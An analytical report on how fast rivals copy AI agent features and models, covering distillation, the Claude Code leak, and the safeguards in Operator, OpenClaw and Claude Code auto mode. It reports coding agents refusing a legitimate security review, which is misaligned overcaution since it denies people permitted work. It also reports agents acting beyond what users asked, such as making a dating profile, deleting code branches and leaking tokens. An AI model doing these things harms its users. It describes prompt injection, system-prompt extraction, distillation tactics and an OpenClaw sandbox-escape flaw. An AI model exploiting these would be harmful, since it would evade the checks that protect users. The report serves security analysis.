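Open models' lag on broad indexes has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, and from about 7 points to 8, which is a small change given how uncertain the scores are. Mozilla reported that the gap on the same index was down to five points by 1 September 2026, but that is a single day's figure, and the gap narrows when a strong open model comes out and widens with the next closed one.

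Individual releases show no steady trend either. On the Progress Index, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days that November. The last three gaps shrink, but Raschka picked out major releases, and a different choice would change that pattern. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

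Open models' progress looks larger when results from before 2025 are included. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AISI, had earlier estimated a general gap of four to eight months, which had narrowed over two years. Most of the improvement on general tests therefore seems to have come before 2026.

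In another series from Mozilla's first edition, the closed models' lead fell from 8.04 points in January 2024 to 0.5 that August and almost nothing in February 2025, then rose to 3.3 by the middle of 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Help Net Security reports that the latest figure comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. These votes measure how good a chatbot's answers seem, which is weak evidence of how well a model works as an agent. The near-tie in February 2025 was due to DeepSeek-R1, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used that model for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 really can do many of the programming and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If they are right, open models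 became more useful as agents while falling slightly behind on chat scores.

Mozilla's doubling times imply that open models are catching up on task length. If both rates held, open models would close the gap in about eleven months. But if their task length doubled every 4.5 months instead of every 3.9, it would take about twenty months. Doubling times estimated from a small number of models can easily be wrong by that much.

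Researchers have measured the clearest narrowing of the gap in hacking. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by six to ten months, compared with four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026. Epoch AI's October figure of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and AISI doesn't treat its lag results as a sign that open models will match those advances as quickly.

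## What makes copying fast, and what can a developer do to slow it?

Copiers work fast because they can see a finished product, rent a strong model and reuse other people's code. A developer can make its model harder to copy, and in October 2026 Anthropic claimed a large improvement in doing so. Developers can do much less to protect a harness.

### What a launch gives away

Launching a feature shows rivals that the idea works, and often that people want it. Programmers mostly ignored Google's Deep Research in December 2024, then rushed to copy OpenAI's version in February 2025, when they had a published GAIA score to aim for. Any customer can also see how the finished product handles many small design choices, such as which command belongs in which menu.

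Rivals sometimes learn about a feature before it launches. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, including several features it had switched off. One was Kairos, which *Inside Claude Code* describes as an agent that would run constantly in the background. OpenAI launched its own always-on agents, Dots, six months later. People who read the code could not see Kairos working or find out whether anyone would pay for it, so the leak gave them less reason to start building their own version than a launch would have.

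### Rented models, borrowed parts and public methods

A copier can have a strong model on the first day because most AI companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets other programs send requests to a model and get answers back. Deep research was an exception, because its version of o3 was not for sale. Hugging Face had to use the older o1, which may explain part of its copy's 12-point deficit. After OpenAI began selling o3 through the API, the free harness Agent S2.5, running o3, beat the model behind Operator on desktop tasks.

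Copiers also reuse existing software. Hugging Face's team already had smolagents and took its tools from Magentic-One, while the developer of OpenWork built on OpenCode. Every open project shortens the work for the next one, although the OpenManus prototype took only three hours, which leaves little room for later prototypes to be faster.

Published methods help with the slower job of training a model. In the week of deep research's launch, the newsletter issue *Deep research brings PhD analysis to ChatGPT* reported that Ai2, an American research institute, had released a large model, Tülu 3 405B, with the full recipe for the later stages of its training. The recipe uses reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward only if a program confirms that its answer is right. Alibaba rewarded its deep research model on the same principle, but a public recipe doesn't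 supply the practice questions, and Alibaba's model came out seven and a half months later.

### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can skip some of that work through distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but doing it with someone else's model without permission is disputed.

Soon after R1 came out in early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of breaking its terms of service by extracting a large amount of training data through the API. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had helped to spot the unusual activity, but within days it was offering R1 on its own cloud service.

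A year later, in a February 2026 memo to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect the answers automatically.

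Anthropic made the most detailed accusations later that month. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
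| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agent reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, image understanding |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so its grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

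If these accusations are right, distillation avoids the slowest part of copying an agent. AgentNet, the collection of recordings used to train OpenCUA, contains about 420,000 steps. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about eight times as many, although only some of them concerned computer use.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later made similar claims in a joint warning on 8 September 2026. According to MeriTalk, the warning named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as Anthropic's original three, and listed GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets along with Claude. The agencies have intelligence that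 companies lack, but they work for a government that wants to hold back Chinese AI.

The accused companies have said little. None of the first three had replied when TechInformed published its report on Anthropic's claims. But when the White House made similar accusations in April, China's embassy called them "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September, the Chinese government dismissed "unfounded accusations" and said that distillation was common across the industry, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

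A longer reply came in June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and keep a monopoly. Tian is right that distillation is widespread, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba's staff used false accounts.

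American companies are also open to a charge of hypocrisy. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that one could accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of training on pirated books and articles taken from the web. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. But Moonshot gives away Kimi K2.5's weights, while Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China.

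Nobody has measured how much distillation shortened the lag. Anthropic claims these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role. The White House's April memo said the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The CUA-Master experiment showed that a stronger teacher helps, but it can't show how many months DeepSeek or Moonshot saved.

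### The Claude Code leak

Software companies usually scramble their code before they publish a program. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic uploaded a new version of Claude Code to npm, a site where programmers share software, and mistakenly included a file that let anyone turn the scrambled code back into readable text. Anthropic blamed human error. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain company, found the file and posted the code, which ran to more than 512,000 lines. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the files contained the harness but not Claude's weights. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

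Readers could now see how Anthropic had solved some awkward problems. Claude Code has more than 40 tools, each with its own permission check. It always keeps a short index of its notes in context, opens the notes only when it needs them, and searches older logs without loading them. When a conversation gets too long, the harness first cuts old tool results, then has the model write a summary, and finally compresses the whole conversation and restores the most recently used files. A rival can learn all this faster by reading it than by experimenting.

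People had made more than 40,000 copies of the leaked code before Anthropic took it down. Anthropic then sent GitHub a takedown notice under American copyright law, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 projects. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one belonged to a developer known as Theo, whose copy contained no leaked code. Anthropic soon cut its demand to one project and 96 copies of it, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*.

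By then, a Korean developer called Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of the harness overnight in a different programming language, Python, and had released it as Claw-Code. It quickly collected about 100,000 GitHub stars. According to heise online's *Claude Code Leak*, its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. It is unclear whether that protects them. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* discusses two unsettled questions: whether copyright covers code that an AI wrote, as Claude wrote much of Claude Code, and whether having another AI rewrite such code infringes that copyright.

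The leak probably sped up copying less than you might guess from those numbers. Free coding agents, such as OpenCode, already existed, so nobody needed Anthropic's code to build one. Claw-Code's stars measure interest, not how well it worked, and its users still had to get a model elsewhere.

### When an AI writes the copy

Codex let one person rewrite a harness overnight. ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate Adobe's, shows the same speed on a much larger job, although it is not a copy of an AI agent. American programmer Brandon Thomas and his team released it in early October 2026. It began with seven programs, including imitations of Photoshop, Premiere and Acrobat, which the team built with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Infobae's *Un programador clonó con IA toda la suite de Adobe* (2026). Anthropic had released that model less than two weeks earlier, but some of the work may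 be older, because Thomas had been programming only with AI tools since February. The suite soon grew to 13 programs, including versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Mint's *What is ArtCraft?* (2026).

Thomas first promised to match all of Adobe's features within a month, but days later he said that matching 99% of them would take months rather than years. Users of the Photoshop imitation reported that it deleted images and merged layers at random, according to Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe*. The reviewer could not open Photoshop files in the imitation, but he found that it did almost everything he needed and had nearly identical menus.

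The tester for Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* (2026) could open Photoshop files, perhaps in a different version, but had more trouble with the other programs. Sharpening a photo left fuzzy marks, and the video editor could not play his camera's footage until he converted it. He concluded that the programs were not stable or complete enough to replace existing software.

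Several of the missing features depend on trained models. When the tester asked the photo program to select his cat, it drew what looked like a round mask, whereas Adobe's program found the cat immediately. To select objects properly, he would have had to install a separate model made by Meta. The program also couldn't generate images from a description. Claude could write menus, filters and file readers in large quantities, but it could not produce the weights of Adobe's models, which have to be trained on data. ArtCraft is therefore evidence of how fast people can copy software, including a harness, but not of how fast they can copy a model.

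Code written this quickly also goes unchecked. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* reports worries about unsafe file handling and privacy in what may be hundreds of thousands of lines of generated code. These worries are more serious for an agent's harness, because it can run commands and read private files.

The law may be a bigger obstacle than the programming. Thomas says his team worked from public specifications and the visible behaviour of Adobe's programs, without copying any code. But one co-founder described the work as reverse-engineering Adobe's tools, which Adobe's terms forbid, and the screens' close resemblance to Adobe's could also cause legal trouble.

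### What can slow a copier down

Developers have six main ways to resist copying, and most of them protect the model.

| Measure | Effect on copies of the harness | Effect on copies of the model | Cost to customers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding the model's reasoning | Very little | Slows them | Answers are harder to check; filters block some honest requests |
| Terms against building competitors | Little | Little, if the copier hides its identity | Legal doubt for researchers who train on a model's answers |
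| Account checks | Very little | Slows them until the copier gets new accounts | Paperwork and delays |
| Limits on outside harnesses | Makes them dearer to run | Slight | Less choice, higher bills |
| Ending a customer's access | Hurts a product that relies on one model | Slight | Users lose a model from a tool they know |
| Not selling the model through an API | Denies them that model | Slows them most | Nobody else can build on the model, and few can test it |

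OpenAI hid the full reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from users in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Anthropic claims in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the measures stop people from moving Claude's reasoning between conversations and accounts, and a two-stage filter blocks attempts to extract it. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks.

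The reduction is Anthropic's own early estimate, and a company can only count the campaigns it knows about. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will work against new techniques. Any effect on open models would also take time to appear, because a laboratory can keep training on the answers it has already collected.

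Hiding an agent's reasoning protects it less than hiding a chatbot's does. When a customer runs Claude in an outside harness, the harness has to receive every click and command to carry it out, so a copier can still record the actions. OpenCUA found that actions alone are poor training material, but it used another model to write the missing reasoning, and a determined rival could do the same.

The new restrictions also cause problems for honest customers. Several developers had to change their software to suit them, and the filter sometimes blocks legitimate requests, which Anthropic may still charge for. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the false-positive rate as below 0.1%. That is low for a single question, but an agent may send hundreds of requests in one task. If the rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a task of 200 requests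 would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block (1 − 0.999^200). The real risk is probably much lower for most tasks, since few resemble an attempt to extract reasoning. Researchers who want to know why a model did something also lose a useful record.

Terms of service are easier to introduce, but also easier to ignore. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models. OpenAI cited them against DeepSeek in 2025, but R1 remained available, even on Microsoft's cloud. Such terms have even less effect on harnesses, because a copier can use a different company's model. Jin, for example, used an OpenAI model to rewrite Anthropic's harness. The terms are most likely to worry law-abiding people, such as university teams that train models partly on answers from Claude or o3.

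Account checks are meant to establish who the customer is. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers used those routes most often. The extra paperwork therefore falls on some of the people whose outside scrutiny is most useful. Distillers can also get around the checks. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the distillers' requests with ordinary ones and replaced any account that Anthropic closed. Some distillers buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with a model, as Tom's Hardware reports, which checks on new accounts can't stop.

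Companies may do better by warning each other, because a distiller who loses access to one model can turn to another. In April the White House promised to share information with companies and help coordinate their defences. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten China's laboratories. Small distillation campaigns are also hard to track. The attack on Gemini that Google gave as an example involved only 100,000 queries.

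Limits on outside harnesses are one of the few measures aimed at the harness itself. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped OpenCode and similar programs from running on its flat-price subscriptions. Users of these programs could still reach Claude through the API, but had to pay for each request. This made the free harnesses more expensive to use with Claude but no harder to write, and many already worked with other companies' models.

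A developer can also cut off a particular customer. In August 2026 OpenAI said it intended to end access for Cursor, a popular programming tool, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, had just bought Cursor. Losing OpenAI's models would hurt Cursor, because users who expect them would have to choose another model or another tool. But Cursor would still have its own harness and other companies' models. The threat may also make other companies wary of building on a single supplier, which would favour open harnesses that can switch between models.

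The most effective measure is for a developer to keep the model out of its API, as OpenAI did with the model behind deep research. Programmers could copy the harness but had to run it on a weaker model. Withholding a model for safety reasons has the same effect on copiers. Customers of the finished product can still collect its answers, however. A Pro subscriber paid $200 a month for 100 deep research queries, so 35 subscriptions would have produced 3,500 reports in a month for $7,000. OPPO's team trained its report-writing model on about that many examples, but those examples recorded every step of the research, which a finished report leaves out. Withholding the model also means that the developer gives up the API income, other companies can't build on the model, and researchers can't run it under controlled conditions to check the developer's claims.

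### The Google memo

The view that such defences are futile predates these agents. In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by Luke Sernau, a Google engineer, under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out.

Sernau wrote two months after the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. Volunteers were already improving the model cheaply with a method called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, LoRA might train two strips of 4,096 by 8, which is 65,536 parameters instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4%. Sernau concluded that one person with a good laptop could now do work that had needed a large research organisation. He also predicted that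 people would not pay for a restricted model if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

He was right about software, as the copies of deep research and Manus showed two years later, but less right about models. LoRA adjusts an existing model, and volunteers with laptops could not train a new one to match GPT-4. Open models took more than a year to match it, and they came from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had large teams and many chips. The lag has since shrunk to a few months on many tests, which is closer to what he expected, but the best open models now need dozens of specialised chips to run.

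Sernau's prediction about customers has been his least accurate. People paid Anthropic $100 or more a month for Cowork while free alternatives were online, and Mozilla's survey found more developers using closed models in production than open ones. A four-month lead is temporary, but a company that regains it with each new model can keep charging for it. Sernau also urged Google to publish the weights of its smaller models. Google began doing so in 2024 with its Gemma models, and it has kept its strongest Gemini models closed.

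## Are the safeguards copied along with the features?

A copy usually has only some of the original's safeguards. It keeps those the developer trained into the model only if the copier can rent the same model. It loses the checks that the developer runs on its own servers. The copier has to rewrite the safeguards in the harness, and users who run the copy themselves can delete them.

### The safeguards in Operator

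OpenAI released Operator with many safeguards and published test results for most of them. The *Operator System Card* (2025) covers harmful requests, mistakes by the model, and websites that try to trick it.

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested the model on 100 everyday tasks. It made 13 mistakes that caused some trouble, eight of which were easy to undo. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI's main remedy was to make Operator ask for confirmation before any action with outside effects, such as placing an order. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

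OpenAI's Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and payment details, and took no screenshots while they typed, according to *Introducing Operator* (2025). On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work, and it paused if they became inactive or left the page.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse some tasks entirely, including banking transactions and share purchases. The model refused 97% of the harmful agent tasks in an internal test. On OpenAI's standard test for needless refusals, it answered 55% of the harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o.

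Attackers can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or email. A second model checked the screen of OpenAI's Operator for such instructions and paused the work if it found any. It caught 76 of 77 attempts and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one test session turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the model in a day, raising the share it caught from 79% to 99%.

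Finally, OpenAI checked conversations for abuse, could ban users, and blocked some websites, such as those of drug and gun retailers. When it later moved Operator to a version of o3, it also listed limits on how much each person could use it, to discourage large-scale abuse.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens to it in a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful or risky tasks | Model | Depends on the model the copier uses |
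| Asking for confirmation | Model and harness | The copier can rewrite the instructions, but not the training |
| Handing over for passwords and payments | Model and harness | The same, and the copier must also stop the screenshots |
| Pausing when the user stops watching | Harness | The copier has to build it, and the user can remove it |
| Blocking websites | Harness | The copier has to build it, and the user can remove it |
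| Watching the screen for malicious instructions | Hosted service | The copier has to supply and pay for another model |
| Checking for abuse, limiting use, banning users | Hosted service | Lost, apart from what the model's provider does |

### What a copy can keep

Operator asked users for confirmation partly because of written instructions. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, extracted the text that OpenAI gave the model at the start of each session. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes the part that told the model to ask before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before minor steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Anyone could copy those instructions into another agent's prompt. But OpenAI also trained the o3 version on examples of when to ask and when to refuse, and copying the instructions would not reproduce that training.

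One of OpenAI's tests suggests how much written instructions and training each contribute. It used 31 prompt injections of kinds that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no defences, the model fell for 62% of them. Written instructions alone reduced this to 47%, and the final model fell for 23%. The instructions, which are easy to copy, therefore lowered the rate by 15 percentage points, and training was probably responsible for most of the further 24-point drop. The test was small, and OpenAI considered only one of the remaining failures truly concerning.

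Operator's protections weakened when its model left the product, even with OpenAI's cooperation. In March 2025 OpenAI began selling the model through its API, which let other developers run it in their own harnesses. The model still refused harmful tasks and asked for confirmation, and OpenAI still warned developers about suspected prompt injections and monitored for abuse. But developers could now rewrite the model's instructions, which made it easier to get the model to break its rules. They could also let it control a whole computer, where a successful attack can do more damage than in a browser. OpenAI recommended human supervision and isolation from the rest of the computer, and supplied ready-made software for the isolation, but developers had to implement both.

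A downloaded open model has even fewer safeguards. It may have been trained to refuse harmful tasks, but its user can retrain it to comply, and no company sees the requests.

### What the first copies included

The early instructions for OpenManus, published by MetaGPT, don't cover permissions, confirmations, or isolating the agent from the rest of the computer. Users create a separate Python environment, but this only keeps software packages apart and doesn't stop the agent from reaching the user's files. The code may have contained checks that the instructions didn't cover, and later versions may have added some.

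Hugging Face's copy of deep research limited the agent's programs to approved Python libraries. It also had less need to ask the user for confirmation, because its text-only browser was made for reading pages, and an agent that only reads can't make a mistaken purchase. That same month, researchers at Hugging Face argued in a paper against fully autonomous agents, saying the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. The copy is compatible with their position as long as it researches one question and then stops, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answer.

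Copiers also have a reason to leave safeguards out, since pauses annoy users. Futurism quoted an Operator user who found the agent "simply too slow". He was also bothered that it didn't ask for help when it clearly needed some, so he wanted better-chosen interruptions rather than none. Some open projects do pause to ask the user, as Codync does before an agent changes a file.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw shows what can happen when many people give an open agent wide access to their own machines. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published it in November 2025. He based it on an assistant he had made earlier rather than copying a particular product. He called it Clawdbot until Anthropic complained that the name infringed its trademark.

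People send requests to OpenClaw through a messaging app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The agent runs on their own computer, with whichever language model they choose, and can read their email, manage their calendar and run commands. It can do new tasks using "skills", which are folders of instructions that anyone can write and share.

By 2 March 2026 the project had 247,000 GitHub stars. By May it had more than 368,000 stars and 12 million downloads, according to ClawSpiral's *State of OpenClaw 2026* (2026), which took the figures from a report by BigHat Group. Stars and downloads don't measure how many people used it regularly. Steinberger had joined OpenAI in February and left the project to a non-profit foundation.

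Security problems appeared almost immediately. In January, Cisco's researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it secretly sent data out of the user's computer. Nobody had properly vetted the shared skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports incidents in which an attacker who obtained an access token (a kind of digital key) could take over the victim's OpenClaw and run any code on the computer.

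OpenClaw's isolation also had a serious flaw. OpenClaw could run the agent inside Docker, a program that separates software from the rest of the computer. But *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) found that OpenClaw applied its settings file without checking it. Someone who could change that file, for example through a malicious plugin, could switch off Docker's protections or give the agent a connection to Docker itself, which the agent could use to escape. The isolation depended entirely on Docker's default settings, which OpenClaw did not enforce. The developers fixed this with 691 lines of new code, including a module that checks the settings.

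Some problems occurred without an attacker. Jack Luo, a computer science student, connected his agent to websites for AI agents to see what it could do. He later found that, without being asked, it had made him a dating profile and was screening possible matches.

One of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that it was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. Yet the foundation's next big release, OpenClaw 2.0 in August, made it easier to install. A reviewer for The Register found that it still stored passwords and keys unencrypted and left the sandbox off by default. The isolation that the developers had repaired therefore protected only people who knew to turn on the sandbox, and easier installation probably brought in more people who didn't.

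### The company versions

With OpenClaw, the open project came first, and Moonshot, Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, then released products based on it. MiniMax advertised that anyone could set up its version in ten seconds. These versions could have been much safer, because a company that hosts an agent can add checks that a downloaded program lacks.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested OpenClaw and the five company products with 205 attacks. All six had substantial weaknesses. Attempts to gather information about a machine or network succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, perhaps because ordinary maintenance uses the same commands. They also varied the model and the harness separately, which shows where some of the protection came from.

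| Type of attack | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4-Mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 0% | 20% | not given |
| Obtaining tools for an attack | 0% | 14% | 57% |
| Spreading to other machines | not given | 8% | 67% |

OpenAI's model refused these attacks inside someone else's harness, so safeguards in a rented model can survive copying. But the harness also made a large difference. Far more attacks on Kimi K2.5 succeeded in Moonshot's own product, KimiClaw, than in plain OpenClaw, even though KimiClaw blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms. Wang and colleagues attribute this to KimiClaw's better coordination of tools and looser limits. A harness that completes long tasks well will also complete attacks well unless something stops it. However, these percentages come from few attempts. The 8% and 67% would fit one success in 12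 attempts and eight in 12.

Using a model from a cautious developer didn't always make an agent safe. In the test, QClaw, Tencent's version, ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and 86% of attempts to obtain passwords or keys succeeded.

Other developers tried to make security the selling point. NVIDIA released an early version of NemoClaw, which ClawSpiral describes as a hardened version of OpenClaw with the company's guardrail software and sandboxes built in. NanoClaw, a smaller alternative, was designed around isolated containers. Wang and colleagues didn't test either one, so their results can't show whether they are safer in practice. Both show that an open harness can have strong restrictions if its developers want them. In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May his company was testing a desktop product based on it.

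### Do people read what they approve?

Confirmations protect people only if they read them. Mozilla's announcement of its report gave no source for its approval figure of up to 93%, which probably comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the same number for permission requests in Claude Code. It explains a feature launched on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and Mozilla published its report later, in July. If Anthropic is the source, the figure in Mozilla's report on open-source AI describes the users of one proprietary agent.

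Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate for permission requests at 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. It also describes a better test, in which a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

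The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was promoting auto mode, in which a second model decides instead of a person. That model blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison pointed out that 11% still got through, although he agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people.

These results cast doubt on one of OpenAI's claims for Operator. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which is close to the 92% of cases in which Operator asked when it should have. But a confirmation prevents a mistake only if the user notices it. If users noticed only 13.6% of mistakes, confirmations would prevent about 12.5% of them (0.92 × 0.136). Operator's users probably did better, because a wrong name on an email is easier to spot than a dangerous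 command, and Operator didn't ask before minor steps. Still, a copy that leaves out confirmations may lose less protection than OpenAI's estimate suggests.

Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. Users of a proprietary harness can therefore remove some of its safeguards too, but not those Anthropic runs on its servers.

### Replacing the user's approval

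Auto mode has two safeguards. A program on Anthropic's servers scans web pages, files and other material for prompt injections before the agent reads them. A second model then judges each risky action before it happens. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

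Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. The early version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

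Copiers could reproduce much of this. Claude Code shows users the default rules on request, and a copier could give similar rules to any capable model. The copier would still have to find a substitute for the scanner on Anthropic's servers and pay for the extra model calls.

The choice of main model may matter more than the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, to test 72 prompt injections ten times each. No attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, and only 0.09% succeeded without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated the reviewer. On these results, an open harness that pays for access to a resistant model could get most of the protection without copying the reviewer.

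### Failures in proprietary agents

Proprietary agents have caused trouble too, and a fair comparison with OpenClaw has to include their failures. Willison (2025) described a demonstration in which a malicious page got Operator to leak a user's private email address. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' mistakes includes a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another where an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. But Anthropic can correct its hosted checks for everyone at once, whereas each OpenClaw user has to install the update.

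Strict refusals can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. After OpenAI's agents accidentally attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could not get the help it needed from closed models and used the open GLM-5.2 instead. Another team asked Claude Code and Codex to check its own open-source agent for security flaws, and both refused.

Open code makes this kind of checking easier. Outside researchers could find the exact lines that left OpenClaw's sandbox unprotected, and anyone can inspect the repair. The public saw Operator's instructions only because Rehberger extracted them. But known flaws can still go unrepaired. In *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, Boysel (2026) followed 116 open agent projects and found that the number of known but unrepaired security flaws had grown about 2.6 times in six months. Some of that growth may come from more people looking for flaws, and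 most of the projects were otherwise healthy.

Developers of open agents also have no shared way to specify what an agent may do unsupervised. Mozilla's report calls this an unsolved problem, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*. A user who has set limits in one agent therefore can't count on carrying them over to another.

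## How long does a feature stay unavailable when one developer withholds it?

A withheld feature may never become unavailable, or it may stay unavailable for more than half a year, depending mostly on whether the developer withheld software or a trained model and on what its rivals had nearly finished. Anthropic was already selling an agent that could operate a whole computer when OpenAI held back one that could use websites. When Anthropic held back a model that was unusually good at hacking, OpenAI had a similar one within a month, but open models were still behind on the hardest attacks that autumn.

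### Three situations

If a rival already sells the feature, anyone who wants it can get it from that rival the same day. A developer that delays its own version can still protect its customers, since many of them won't look for another supplier.

In other cases nobody sells the feature, but companies sell access to a model that could power it. Only the harness is missing, so the wait depends more on when somebody thinks of the feature and wants it than on how hard it is to build. When the Claude Code leak revealed Kairos, the always-on agent that Anthropic had left switched off, people had already been running OpenClaw on rented models for four months, so anyone with some technical skill could have a similar feature. The company renting out the model still has some control, because it can close a customer's account or train the model to refuse certain tasks.

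A feature stays unavailable longest when a developer withholds the model itself and nobody else offers one as good, because another laboratory then has to train one. A well-funded rival may already be close to finishing, while open models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones at hacking.

One product can involve both a harness that is easy to copy and a withheld model, as deep research did.

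### Why copies of launched products are a poor guide

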